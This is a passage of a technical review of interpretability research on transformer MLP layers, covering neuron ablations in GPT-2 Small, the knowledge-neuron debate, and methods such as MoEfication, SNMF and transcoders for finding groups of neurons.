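| 6/7 | 49.3 | 56.5 | 14.7% | 0.90 |
| 7/7 | 39.5 | 43.5 | 10.1% | 0.85 |

Removing the layer raises perplexity at every level, and the increase is largest at 0/7. Over all tokens, the increase is 16.9 per cent.

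But tokens at 0/7 are rare. If we convert the increases into log probabilities and weight them by the number of tokens, the 0/7 tokens account for only 5 per cent of the layer's total benefit, while tokens at 5/7 or above account for 61 per cent. So most of the layer's benefit to prediction comes in the regime where Balogh describes its output as mostly noise.

The ablation also can't show why the layer matters more at 0/7. Balogh attributes the difference to nonlinear processing, but zeroing the output removes everything the layer adds, including the part a linear map could supply. The output is 2.8 times as long at 0/7 as at 7/7, so removing it also changes the final normalisation more. Replacing the output with a linear approximation, or removing it while holding σ fixed, would distinguish between these explanations.

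### Does the layer harm prediction at high consensus?

The last column of the table seems to contradict the others, because from 4/7 upwards the correct token has a lower mean probability with the layer than without it. Balogh concludes that the layer is unnecessary on these tokens and mildly harmful. Balogh's *Darkness Visible*, which counts consensus differently, reports a similar crossover. There, the layer raises the mean probability by 1.4 percentage points at 4/7, but lowers it by 0.4 points at 5/7 and 2.0 points at 7/7.

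A lower mean probability is compatible with better perplexity. Suppose there are only two tokens to predict, one easy and one hard:

| Probability of the correct token | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy token | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Hard token | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Mean probability | 0.455 | 0.415 |
| Perplexity | 10.5 | 6.5 |

The mean probability falls because the easy token loses 0.10 and the hard one gains only 0.02. Perplexity depends instead on the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and the hard token's probability triples while the easy token's falls by a ninth.

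Perplexity is the better measure of prediction here, because an overconfident model can score higher on mean probability. Suppose that in some context the next word is "cat" 60 per cent of the time and "dog" 40 per cent. A model that gives exactly these probabilities assigns the correct word a probability of 0.52 on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that always gives "cat" a probability of 1 averages 0.60, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives "dog" a probability of 0.

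Weighted by the number of tokens at each level, the changes in *Darkness Visible* amount to a drop of about 1 percentage point in mean probability over all tokens. By this measure, GPT-2 Small would do better without its last MLP. But accuracy improves at 7/7, where the layer moves 7,674 correct tokens into first place and 3,530 out of it, a net gain of about 5 percentage points.

The remaining evidence of harm is the correct token's average rank, which worsens by 4.9 places at 7/7 but improves at every other level (including by 13.4 places at 6/7). The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a few correct tokens with very low ranks can dominate this average.

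The most likely explanation is that the layer makes the model less confident at high consensus. It takes some probability from tokens that were already well predicted and gives more to correct tokens that the model had underrated. The layer contains six entropy neurons, which can have this effect, but neither preprint tests whether they cause it.

### What would skipping the layer cost?

Both preprints propose skipping the layer on high-consensus tokens to save computation. According to *Darkness Visible*, this should improve predictions on those tokens, but the paper does not test the effect on perplexity.

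We can calculate that effect from the first preprint's table. No later layer uses the last MLP's output, so skipping the MLP at one position changes only the prediction made there. Skipping it on the 25.9 per cent of tokens at 7/7 would raise overall perplexity by about 2.5 per cent, from 32.3 to 33.1. Skipping it on all tokens at 5/7 and above would raise perplexity by about 10 per cent. *Darkness Visible* places more tokens at 7/7 (about 38 per cent), so the increase under its definition may differ.

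Skipping this MLP at 7/7 would avoid only about 2 per cent of the model's MLP computation, because the model has twelve MLPs.

Replacing a layer with an approximation that takes little compute might be better than skipping it entirely. *Informed Routing in LLMs* (2025) replaces the choice between running and skipping an attention or MLP unit with a choice between running and approximating it.

*Duo-LLM* (2024) suggests how much choosing the right MLPs for each token could help. Its model has a small and a big MLP at each layer, and an "oracle" picks the best combination for each token. With only one big MLP per token, the oracle achieves lower perplexity than the model does with big MLPs at every layer. But the oracle picks the combination that minimises each token's loss, which requires knowing the correct next token. Trained routers don't have that information, and they performed worse.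 Consensus levels would be useful for skipping the layer only if they identified tokens on which it worsens the log probability, and on average they don't.

### Which tokens need the nonlinearity?

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh replaced the MLP with a linear map, which takes less compute, and measured how much each token's loss increased. The increases were very uneven. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median increase was 0.003, but 5 per cent of tokens had increases above 0.45, which means the correct token's probability fell by more than a third.

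Identifying these tokens in advance is difficult. Balogh trained gates to tell tokens with above-median increases from the rest. Given one token of each kind, the gates rank them correctly 54 to 61 per cent of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Thirteen features of the token, including its frequency and part of speech, explain at most 1.3 per cent of the variation in the three layers he tested. Consensus levels might predict the need for nonlinearity better, but neither consensus preprint compares them with the increases caused by a linear replacement.

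In the same paper, replacing the last MLP in GPT-2 Medium with a linear map raises perplexity by 12.3 per cent, compared with under 3.5 per cent for most middle layers. This is a reason not to treat a last MLP as mostly dispensable.

These results all come from one researcher. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) provides an independent comparison. It fits the best linear map to each MLP in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and llama-160m, then measures how much of the variance in that MLP's output the map explains on held-out text.

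A linear map explains 71 per cent of the variance in the output of GPT-2 Small's last MLP. This agrees well with Balogh's measurements, in which the part that a linear map misses is about half as long as the output and so has about a quarter of its squared length. Balogh considers this layer the most nonlinear because the missed part is longest there, but it is long mainly because the whole output is long. As a share of the output, the missed part is largest in the middle of the model, in layers 5 to 9, where linear maps explain only 22 to 40 per cent of the variance.

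Whipp also found that replacing an MLP with a linear map can harm the model even when the map fits well. In llama-160m, a linear map explains 96 per cent of the variance in the first MLP's output, but replacing the MLP with it raises perplexity by 76, from about 41. In GPT-2 Small, a linear map explains only 79 per cent of the variance in the first MLP's output, but the replacement raises perplexity by only 2.6, from about 64.

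This adds to the doubt about Balogh's method of finding the regimes, which ranks tokens by the length of the linear map's error. But Whipp's figures are averages over all tokens in a layer, so we can't tell from them which tokens the ranking gets wrong.

### Does N2123 control the regime?

Setting N2123 to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1 per cent at every consensus level. Forcing it on at high consensus also has no measurable effect. Balogh therefore calls the neuron diagnostic rather than causal, meaning that its activation indicates the level of consensus but has little effect on the model's predictions.

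This conclusion is sound, but it conflicts with his earlier statement that N2123 "triggers" the layer's full nonlinear computation. The architecture already rules out such triggering, because neurons in one MLP don't feed into each other and no later layer can respond to N2123. The knockout tests only whether the neuron's own contribution matters.

The layer's input must therefore determine the regime, and that input depends on the token embeddings, the earlier layers and the last attention block. Stolfo and colleagues found that disabling an induction head made N2123 less active in repeated text, which is a partial clue to what sets the regime. Balogh didn't intervene on earlier components. A direct test would change one of them and check whether the consensus neurons become inactive as N2123 becomes active, and whether the layer's effect on perplexity also changes.

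### Do the neurons with the largest outputs matter most?

*Darkness Visible* names 20 neurons, including N2123 itself, that are often active on tokens where N2123's activation exceeds 1.0, and sorts them into three tiers. Balogh then set each tier to zero and measured perplexity over 204,800 tokens.

| Tier | Neurons | How often each is active on exception tokens | Share of output length there | Change in perplexity when zeroed (95% interval) |
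|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | 90–100% | 54% | +0.2% (+0.1 to +0.4) |
| Differentiators | 10 | 35–88% | 23% | +1.3% (+0.9 to +1.7) |
| Specialists | 5 | 14–37% | 4% | −0.3% (−0.6 to −0.1) |
| All three | 20 | – | – | +2.1% (+1.6 to +2.5) |

According to Balogh, the core neurons promote common function words, the differentiators suppress wrong candidates and help complete words split into fragments, and the specialists detect boundaries such as paragraph breaks.

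Output length is a poor guide to importance here. The core accounts for more than twice as much of the length as the differentiators, but removing it affects perplexity only about a sixth as much as removing them. That small average effect combines a 2.4 per cent rise in perplexity at low consensus with a 0.4 per cent fall at high consensus.

Three of the five core neurons are entropy neurons, which helps explain why their outputs are so long but have so little effect on the order of the candidates.

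Two of the differentiators, N584 and N2378, are also entropy neurons. Balogh describes them as a suppression pair because they tend to be active on the same tokens. But entropy neurons write mostly into directions that the unembedding maps close to zero, so they are more likely to change the confidence of the whole prediction than to lower the logits of particular wrong words. Repeating the ablation with σ held fixed would show how much of the differentiators' 1.3 per cent comes from this change in confidence.

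The effects of removing each of the three tiers separately add up to 1.2 per cent, but removing them together has an effect of 2.1 per cent. Their contributions add exactly in the residual stream, so the difference must arise in the final normalisation and the softmax. The effect of removing one tier therefore depends partly on whether the others are still there.

Even the joint effect is much smaller than the 16.9 per cent effect of removing the whole layer, so the other 3,052 neurons, including the seven consensus neurons, must account for most of the layer's benefit. Neither preprint reports ablating the consensus neurons on their own, so we don't know how much they contribute.

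Balogh also adds the tiers to the residual stream one at a time to show what each does. For a sentence about astronauts landing on the moon in 1969, the top prediction is "moon" before the MLP, a function word after the core is added, and "moon" again after all the neurons are added. Ten of twelve prompts follow this pattern. However, the layer adds all its contributions at once, so the model never passes through these intermediate states. Adding the contributions in another order would give different intermediate predictions but the same final one.

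### Do "knowledge neurons" store facts?

Balogh argues that the last MLP adjusts predictions rather than retrieving facts. His claim bears on an older dispute about whether a few neurons can store a fact.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT-base, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored every MLP neuron at the blank by a method called integrated gradients:

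scoreᵢ = aᵢ × ∫ P′(αaᵢ) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

Here aᵢ is the neuron's actual activation, P is the probability of the right answer as a function of that activation, and P′ is the slope of P. The integral adds up the slope as the activation rises from zero to aᵢ. Because the formula changes only one neuron, the score equals P(aᵢ) − P(0), which is the probability lost when that neuron is set to zero.

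They then narrowed the list in two steps:

1. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than a fifth of the highest score.
2. Among these, keep the ones that recur across most paraphrases of the same fact, to filter out neurons that respond to wording or grammar.

They adjusted the second cut-off for each kind of fact until an average of two to five neurons per fact remained. The resulting average of 4.13 neurons per fact therefore reflects that choice and doesn't show how many neurons a fact needs.

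Setting a fact's neurons to zero reduced the right answer's probability by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. The drop is weak evidence because the method selects neurons whose removal lowers this probability. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts of different kinds shared 0.09. On new web text, the neurons were also more active when a passage mentioned both the subject and the answer than when it mentioned only the subject.

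Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the output vectors of about four neurons. The new answer became the top prediction in 34 per cent of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. But the edit adds a large multiple of the new answer's embedding to those vectors, so its success shows only that the neurons are active on the prompt and can influence the answer. They could do this without having stored the old fact.

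### The critique from grammar

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar in BERT. They found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that", and another for the plural "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words in general, including "several" and "two".

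It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun but more often goes with plurals. Niu and colleagues infer that these neurons reflect which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar, and describe what MLPs store as "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

Their second objection is that the neurons rarely determine the answer. Suppressing them reversed at most 5.2 per cent of the grammatical choices. For facts, they cite tests on two other models in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded 1.7 to 47.9 per cent of the time.

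These results are strong evidence against the idea that a few neurons hold a whole fact, but weaker evidence that the neurons hold no factual information. If many components add to an answer's score, removing a few will often leave that answer with the highest score, even if each removed component contributed something specific to the fact. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) also found pairs of neurons where suppressing either one has little effect but suppressing both substantially lowers the right answer's probability.

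Niu and colleagues also examined ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing MLP weights. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". This is better evidence for their "token expression" account than the grammar neurons are, because it tests whether a change to a fact carries over to its paraphrases.

### Balogh's test in GPT-2 Small

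Balogh applied integrated gradients to the last MLP of GPT-2 Small on 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of them were among the 27 he had already named (seven consensus neurons and 20 exception neurons). Twenty neurons chosen at random would include about 0.18 of the 27 on average. Eight of the 27 appeared for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter".

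Setting each prompt's 20 neurons to zero raised the right answer's probability by 8 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 prompts, hardly changed for two and fell for one. Balogh concludes that the neurons direct information that attention has already supplied and do not store facts.

The repeated neurons are good evidence against fact-specific storage among the highest-ranked neurons in this layer. The knockout is harder to interpret, because removing a single neuron with a high positive score should lower the right answer's probability. In the last layer, neurons' contributions add in the logits, apart from their effect on σ, so we wouldn't expect 20 such neurons together to lower the answer's probability. Balogh may have ranked neurons by the absolute value of their scores, or implemented the method differently from the formula.

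The measure is also a problem because two of the eight recurring neurons, N1611 and N2910, are entropy neurons. If removing them makes the model more confident, the probability of an answer it already favours will rise even if the neurons had nothing to do with the fact. Removing all 20 exception neurons worsens perplexity on ordinary text, so a gain on 20 factual prompts doesn't show that such neurons generally interfere with good predictions.

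In a second test, Balogh added up the contributions of the unnamed neurons on 160 factual prompts, without the rest of the residual stream. The right answer reached the top ten on only 18 prompts. It ranked first for "300,000 km per second", where few words fit, but 6,092nd for "Paris" as the capital of France. So these neurons rarely produce the fact by themselves. They could still help by raising "Paris" more than "Berlin", even if they raise many unrelated words more than either, because the rest of the stream could keep those words from ranking first.

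These results don't settle the claims about BERT, and Balogh leaves that question open. Dai and colleagues searched every layer and kept about four neurons per fact, whereas Balogh took 20 from one layer, whether or not the most important neurons were there. BERT also uses the words after the blank, and its topmost layers, where Dai and colleagues found most of their neurons, may not do the same job as GPT-2's last layer.

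Balogh's test doesn't settle whether GPT-2's middle layers store facts either. By the time the last MLP acts on the final token, earlier MLPs may have retrieved the fact at the subject's position and attention may have copied it forward. The last MLP would then have little left to retrieve, even if other MLPs had stored the fact. Balogh nevertheless extends his conclusion to ROME, arguing that its edits change routing rather than stored facts. According to ROME, a middle-layer MLP stores the fact, so testing Balogh's claim would require intervening there, at the subject's tokens, with paraphrases and unrelated facts as controls.

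## Do MLP neurons form specialised groups, and how are the groups found?

Neurons can form a group in at least three senses. They may be active on the same tokens, they may have similar output vectors, or the same kind of prediction may depend on all of them. None of these implies the others. In the modular addition networks, for example, pairs of neurons with opposite output vectors combine to produce one wave.

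The order of the neurons in an MLP is arbitrary, so the members of a group don't sit next to each other and researchers need an algorithm to find them. Most of these algorithms return groups whatever the data look like, so it is important to compare the results with random groups.

### Splitting a layer into experts

Some language models replace the MLP with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller MLPs from which a router selects a few for each token. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, asked whether ordinary MLPs already contain such experts. They worked with T5, a family of ReLU models, and split each MLP into groups of 32 neurons without changing any weights. They compared two ways of doing this:

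- Similar reading weights: treat each neuron's reading weights as a point and run k-means, which repeatedly assigns points to the nearest cluster centre and moves each centre to the average of its points. They used a version that keeps the clusters equal in size.
- Joint activation: link each pair of neurons with a strength equal to the product of their activations, added up over all inputs on which both are active. Then divide the neurons into groups so that most of the strong links fall inside a group.

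T5-Large's 4,096 neurons per layer form 128 groups. The researchers let each layer use about 26 groups (20 per cent) on each input. An ideal selector computed every activation first and took the groups with the largest totals. A trained selector predicted those totals from the layer's input. The table shows the accuracy on judging film reviews (SST-2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and reading comprehension (RACE).

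| Groups | Selector | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | – | 96.2% | 89.5% | 81.3% |
| Random | Ideal | 95.9% | 87.3% | 80.0% |
| Similar reading weights | Ideal | 95.5% | 88.8% | 80.9% |
| Joint activation | Ideal | 96.3% | 89.1% | 80.8% |
| Random | Trained | 94.1% | 84.1% | 75.0% |
| Similar reading weights | Trained | 95.9% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
| Joint activation | Trained | 95.4% | 87.5% | 79.0% |

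With the ideal selector, random groups do nearly as well as the others, so the high accuracy with a fifth of the neurons comes mostly from sparse activity. On 90 per cent of inputs, fewer than 5 per cent of T5-Large's neurons, or about 205 per layer, are active. A selector that picks the groups with the most activity can include many of the strongest neurons even if the groups are arbitrary.

The trained selector gives better evidence that the groups are real, because with it they beat random groups by up to 4 percentage points. When a group's neurons respond to similar inputs, it is easier to predict whether the group will be active.

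Some groups are much more specialised than others. In T5-Small, the selector picked some groups on more than 80 per cent of inputs and others on fewer than 10 per cent. Inputs that activated a rarely used group resembled one another, while inputs that activated an often used group were hardly more alike than inputs in general.

This method puts every neuron into exactly one group of a fixed size, so it can't show that a neuron takes part in several. It also relies on ReLU's exact zeros. BERT-Large uses GELU, so Zhang and colleagues had to replace GELU with ReLU and train the model for another 400 steps before applying the method. In gated models, large activations of opposite sign could also cancel out in a group's total.

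### Do the experts have different functions?

Neurons that are active together may not perform a recognisable function together. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do in T5, using 576 yes-or-no distinctions. Of these, 529 were between two senses of a word, 39 were between true and false facts of one kind, and 8 came from standard language tasks.

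For each distinction, the researchers scored how well each neuron's highest activation in a text separated the two classes, and selected the top-scoring 1 per cent of neurons in each layer. They then counted how many of these neurons fell into each of 16 groups. A group counted as functional for word senses, facts or tasks if it held more of the relevant neurons than expected by chance (p < 0.001).

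| Kind of distinction | Functional groups, random split | Functional groups, MoEfication split |
|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 25.2% | 33.8% |
| Facts | 6.1% | 21.4% |
| Tasks | 0.7% | 12.0% |

A quarter of the random groups pass the test for word senses. The test assumes that the distinctions are independent, but the same neurons do well on many of them, so a random group that happens to contain a few such neurons will pass. The useful figure is therefore the difference between the two columns, which is modest for word senses and much clearer for facts and tasks. Even so, 88 per cent of the groups have no detectable specialisation in tasks.

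The researchers also added noise to the groups that scored highest on four of the tasks. Doing this to 10 per cent of the groups in the last four layers reduced accuracy by nearly 30 per cent, to about the level of guessing. Adding noise to the same number of individually high-scoring neurons reduced accuracy less, which they take as evidence that the neurons in a group cooperate. But they didn't add noise to randomly chosen groups, so the drop may partly reflect how active the chosen groups are in general.

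The groups seem to stabilise earlier in training than their individual neurons. When Zhang and colleagues trained T5 from scratch, the ranking of groups on each distinction was largely stable after about 15 per cent of training, compared with about 75 per cent for single neurons. Averaging over many neurons probably doesn't fully explain this difference, because randomly composed groups also took longer to stabilise. The researchers defined the groups using the finished model, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have found them early in training.

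### Neurons that matter for rare words

We can also start from an effect on the output and collect the neurons that produce it. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) ranks neurons by how much each one affects the loss on rare tokens, then plots the size of the effect against the rank, with both on logarithmic scales. Three ranges appear:

1. About 1 per cent of neurons form a plateau at the top, with effects larger than the rest of the curve would suggest.
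2. The next neurons follow a power law, which is a straight line on this plot. If the tenth neuron on such a line has half the effect of the first, the hundredth has a quarter.
3. The effects of the remaining neurons, which are the majority, fall off much faster.

For common tokens, the power law continues to the top of the ranking, with no plateau. This comparison matters because any ranking has a top 1 per cent, whether or not those neurons form a distinct group. The plateau for rare tokens suggests that they depend on a few neurons with unusually large effects.

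It is less clear whether these neurons form a group in any other sense. *Emergent Specialization*, from May 2025, describes them as a coordinated subnetwork whose members tend to be active together and not with other neurons. *No Clustering, No Routing*, published four months later by one of the same researchers, used graph-based clustering in GPT-2 XL and Pythia models and found that the neurons form no separate module. It also found no attention heads that preferentially direct rare tokens to these neurons.

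Both findings could be true. Suppose the activations of two rare-token neurons typically have a correlation of 0.2, while those of a rare-token neuron and another neuron typically have a correlation of 0.05. The rare-token neurons are then active together more than we would expect. But if each of them also has correlations of 0.6 with a few neurons outside this group, a clustering algorithm will put it with those neurons, and the rare-token neurons will end up in different clusters.

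Ranking neurons by their separate effects can't show whether they depend on each other. It also misses neurons that can stand in for one another, because removing just one of them has little effect.

### Features as weighted sets of neurons

The methods described so far treat a neuron as either in a group or outside it. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, instead give each neuron a weight in each of several overlapping groups. They put a layer's activations in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and look for two smaller matrices whose product is close to it:

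A ≈ ZY

The method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF). Each column of Z is a feature and lists how strongly each neuron takes part in it. Each column of Y gives the amount of every feature on one token. These amounts can't be negative, so features can only be added.

Here is an example of A with three neurons and four tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
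| Neuron 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Two features reproduce it exactly: P = (2, 1, 0) and Q = (2, 0, −1). Token 1 contains P, token 2 contains Q, token 3 contains 2P, and token 4 contains P + Q. Neuron 1 belongs to both features. When P is present, it adds 2v₁ + v₂ to the residual stream, where v₁ and v₂ are the output vectors of the first two neurons.

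The older, fully non-negative version of the method also requires A and Z to have no negative entries. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this doesn't suit neural activations, which can be negative.

To find the features, the algorithm starts with random matrices, then alternates between computing the best Z for the current Y and improving Y while keeping it non-negative. It also sets all but the largest entries in each column of Z to zero, so each feature uses few neurons.

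That last step affects which groups are found. In the example, we could replace P with P′ = (1, 1, 0.5). Token 1 would then be P′ + 0.5Q, which still equals (2, 1, 0), and the other tokens can also be reproduced exactly. We can't tell from the activations alone which pair of features is right. If we prefer features that use few neurons, we choose P, which uses two, over P′, which uses three. With real activations, the groups can therefore depend on how many features and how many neurons per feature the researchers allow.

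Shafran and colleagues tested whether the features influence what a model writes. They took 100 features from each of several layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, amplified them one at a time, and had the model continue the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini then scored the text on whether it expressed the feature's concept and was fluent. SNMF features scored higher than features from sparse autoencoders in every layer tested, and often matched or beat a supervised method that takes the difference between average activations on texts with and without a concept.

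One of the autoencoders had the same number of features and the same training text, so the advantage doesn't come only from having fewer, broader features. But each feature's score was its best across seven strengths and both signs, so the scores reflect favourable settings. The researchers also used fewer than 500 features per layer, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that large-scale comparisons with sparse autoencoders are still scarce.

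### A shared core and neurons for each weekday

The weights in Z also show how related features share neurons. Shafran and colleagues found that the features for the seven days of the week share a core set of neurons, and that each day also has neurons of its own. Saturday and Sunday share additional neurons, as do the five weekdays.

In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core neurons raised the logits of all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying one day's exclusive neurons raised that day's logit and lowered the other days' logits in 40 of 42 cases. The two exceptions involved neighbouring days. Thursday's neurons slightly raised the logit for Wednesday, and Saturday's neurons raised the logit for Sunday.

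The exclusive neurons favour their day in different ways. Monday's neurons raise the "Monday" logit by 2.0 and lower those of the other days by 0.8 on average. Tuesday's neurons raise the "Tuesday" logit by only 0.5 but lower the others by 2.7. Both sets give their day a lead of about 3 over the other six, and only differences between logits matter. A method that looked only for neurons promoting "Tuesday" might miss most of the Tuesday neurons' effect.

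The core and exclusive neurons resemble the components that Chughtai and colleagues found for factual recall in Pythia-2.8B, some of which raise the logits of every answer of the right type while others favour a particular answer. However, the weekday experiment forced the neurons to high values, so their usual contributions may be smaller or combine differently.

### Archetypal contexts

In a November 2026 preprint, *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, Nordfors argues that Qwen3.8-27B stores abstract patterns, such as a tipping point, separately from the topics they apply to. He identified overlapping sets of neurons, one for each of several patterns and topics. Each set contains 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4 per cent of the model's 1.1 million.

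He gave the model short texts and asked it to name the pattern and the subject. Then he set one pattern's neurons to zero in every layer. For a text on research funding, the model had originally named "tipping point" as the pattern and "science policy" as the subject. With the tipping-point neurons set to zero, it named a different pattern but the same subject. Zeroing at least as many random neurons changed neither answer. In ten English texts, the model also still named the original pattern when he zeroed another pattern's neurons. This is a better control than random neurons because another pattern's neurons also have an important function.

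The paper's 14 example texts are not a representative sample. Nordfors reports that silencing a pattern's neurons removed the pattern on most of his test texts but left the topic intact less often, and he chose the examples where the topic stayed intact. This selection greatly weakens the evidence for the paper's main claim, the separation of pattern from topic.

Some of the examples are also doubtful. After silencing, the model's answer gave the subject of a text on collapsing ecosystems as "Ecological Nonsense" and included the claim that the text's terms do not exist in real ecology, yet the paper counts the topic as preserved. In another case, the paper counts the pattern as lost although the answer changed only from "network effects" to "self-feeding loop".

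Other researchers can repeat the tests because Nordfors has released the neuron sets and the code. But he does not describe how he built the sets, so nobody can yet check whether the same method would find equally convincing sets for arbitrary groups of texts. He also notes that most neurons in a set contribute to several patterns or topics. If the sets are real, they are therefore overlapping combinations, like those in SNMF, rather than separate modules.

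### Imitating the layer with a transcoder

Sparse autoencoders and SNMF re-express activations that the model has already computed. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to imitate the whole MLP. It reads the same input h and predicts the layer's output as a sum over its own units:

MLP(h) ≈ Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + c

Here zⱼ is the activation of unit j, dⱼ is its output direction and c is a constant. A transcoder usually has many more units than the layer has neurons, but it is trained so that only a few are active on any token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) distinguishes this per-layer kind from cross-layer transcoders, which read one MLP's input and predict contributions to the outputs of that MLP and all later ones.

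If one unit reproduces what several neurons do together, the function may span those neurons. We can't tell this from the unit's output direction alone, because an MLP usually has more output vectors than the residual stream has dimensions, so there are many ways to write almost any direction as a combination of them. We also need to know that the neurons are active when the unit is.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the units of 13 transcoders with single neurons in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. These models have gated MLPs, so the researchers first split each neuron into two. When the gate value is large, Swish passes it through almost unchanged and the activation is roughly a product:

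(g · h)(w · h) = ¼[((w + g) · h)² − ((w − g) · h)²]

The activation is therefore strongly positive only when the input lies far along w + g, and strongly negative only when it lies far along w − g. The researchers treated these as two separate reading directions with opposite output vectors.

They counted a unit as matching a neuron if its reading and output directions both had a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In late layers, matching units account for more than half of unit activations. These units make up a smaller share of the dictionary, from 5.9 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to 37.1 per cent in the 27-billion-parameter one, but each is active much more often than the other units. Matches are much less common in early layers.

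Many apparently new features are therefore single neurons, or parts of them. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a matching unit is typically active only about a third as often as its neuron. It may pick out the neuron's strongest activations, which tend to have one clear meaning, and leave out weaker ones in other contexts.

### Are the remaining units real groups?

A transcoder's other units might represent functions that span several neurons, or they might be accidents of training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting weights and counted the units that appeared in both. The table gives their results for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The last column is calculated from the others.

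| Units in the transcoder | Found in both | Of these, matching one neuron | Not matching one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

The researchers emphasise that most of the reproducible units match single neurons and that very wide transcoders add few new ones, which is correct for most of the sizes they tried. But the number of reproducible units that don't match a single neuron grows from 2,200 to 11,500, and in the widest transcoder these units are the majority. Some may narrowly miss the cut-off for a match. The rest are good candidates for functions that several neurons share.

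Further evidence suggests that many of the non-matching units don't describe how the layer works. The researchers compared the Jacobian of each transcoder with that of the real MLP, to see whether both respond alike to small changes in the input. In the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the matching units alone, but about 0.05 for the other units alone. Those other units help to reproduce the output, but they don't respond to changes in the input as the MLP does.

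Keeping only the most active neurons may even replace the layer better than a transcoder does. With about 50 sign-split neurons per token and a learned linear correction, the model's next-token probabilities stayed closer to the original than with a transcoder, although the layer's output was less accurate. The correction was trained partly to preserve these probabilities, which gives the neurons an advantage over transcoders trained only to reproduce the layer's output.

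Three of the paper's examples show different relations between neurons and functions:

- Common two-word phrases: out of 1,500 phrases, transcoder units responded most strongly to the intended phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, and single neurons in almost none.
- The colour red: when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and each also responds to unrelated things. Some transcoder units combine two to four neurons and respond more specifically to red.
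- Addition: earlier research traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, whose activity repeats with certain periods. Most of the corresponding transcoder units each match one of these neurons. Removing the contributions of the matching units lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent.

Addition in this model therefore spans many neurons. Most of the transcoder's relevant units correspond to single neurons, and none combines the whole group, so researchers still have to work out that these units belong together.

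### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition is a method for finding groups in the weights instead of the activations. It splits a weight matrix into a sum of simpler matrices, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input.

For example, suppose three neurons read two features, x and y, with the weights (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). We could split the matrix of these weights into three parts, one for each neuron. Or we could split it into two parts, one that feeds x to neurons 1 and 2 and one that feeds y to neurons 2 and 3. In both cases, the parts add up to the original matrix. But if the input contains only x, the first split needs two parts and the second needs one. The second is therefore preferable, and it shows that the response to x spans two neurons, one of which also responds to y.

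*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) proposes treating a layer's weight matrix as the product of two hidden matrices. The first turns the previous layer's neuron activations into separate features, and the second packs newly computed features back into fewer neurons. These matrices are supposed to be present already in the model's weights, unlike a transcoder, which is a separately trained network.

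The weights alone can't establish this, because any matrix can be written as the product of many different pairs of matrices. A convincing split also has to predict which parts the model can do without on a given input. One advantage over transcoders is that the parts must add up to the model's actual weights, so they can't introduce a computation that the layer doesn't perform.

### Groups that feed one neuron in a later layer

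Neurons in different layers can form groups too, for example if they all influence the same later neuron. Knittel and Pfister tested whether a small set of earlier neurons and attention outputs is enough to preserve a neuron's activation. They scored each earlier component s by how much its contribution to the neuron's input varies:

score = (w · uₛ)² × Var(ĉₛ)

Here w is the later neuron's reading weights, uₛ is the component's output vector and ĉₛ is the component's activation after normalisation. A component scores highly if it writes in a direction the neuron reads and its activation varies a lot.

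They kept the highest-scoring components, set the rest to their averages and compared the neuron's resulting input with the original. In most layers of the GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B, keeping 5 per cent of the components was enough that, more than 90 per cent of the time, a token on which the neuron is active ranked above one on which it isn't.

Five per cent is still a large group, about 2,150 components for a neuron in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, which has 33,792 earlier neurons and 9,216 attention outputs before it. Far fewer contribute on any one token, because most of the neurons are inactive. The layers immediately before the target neuron usually supply a disproportionate share.

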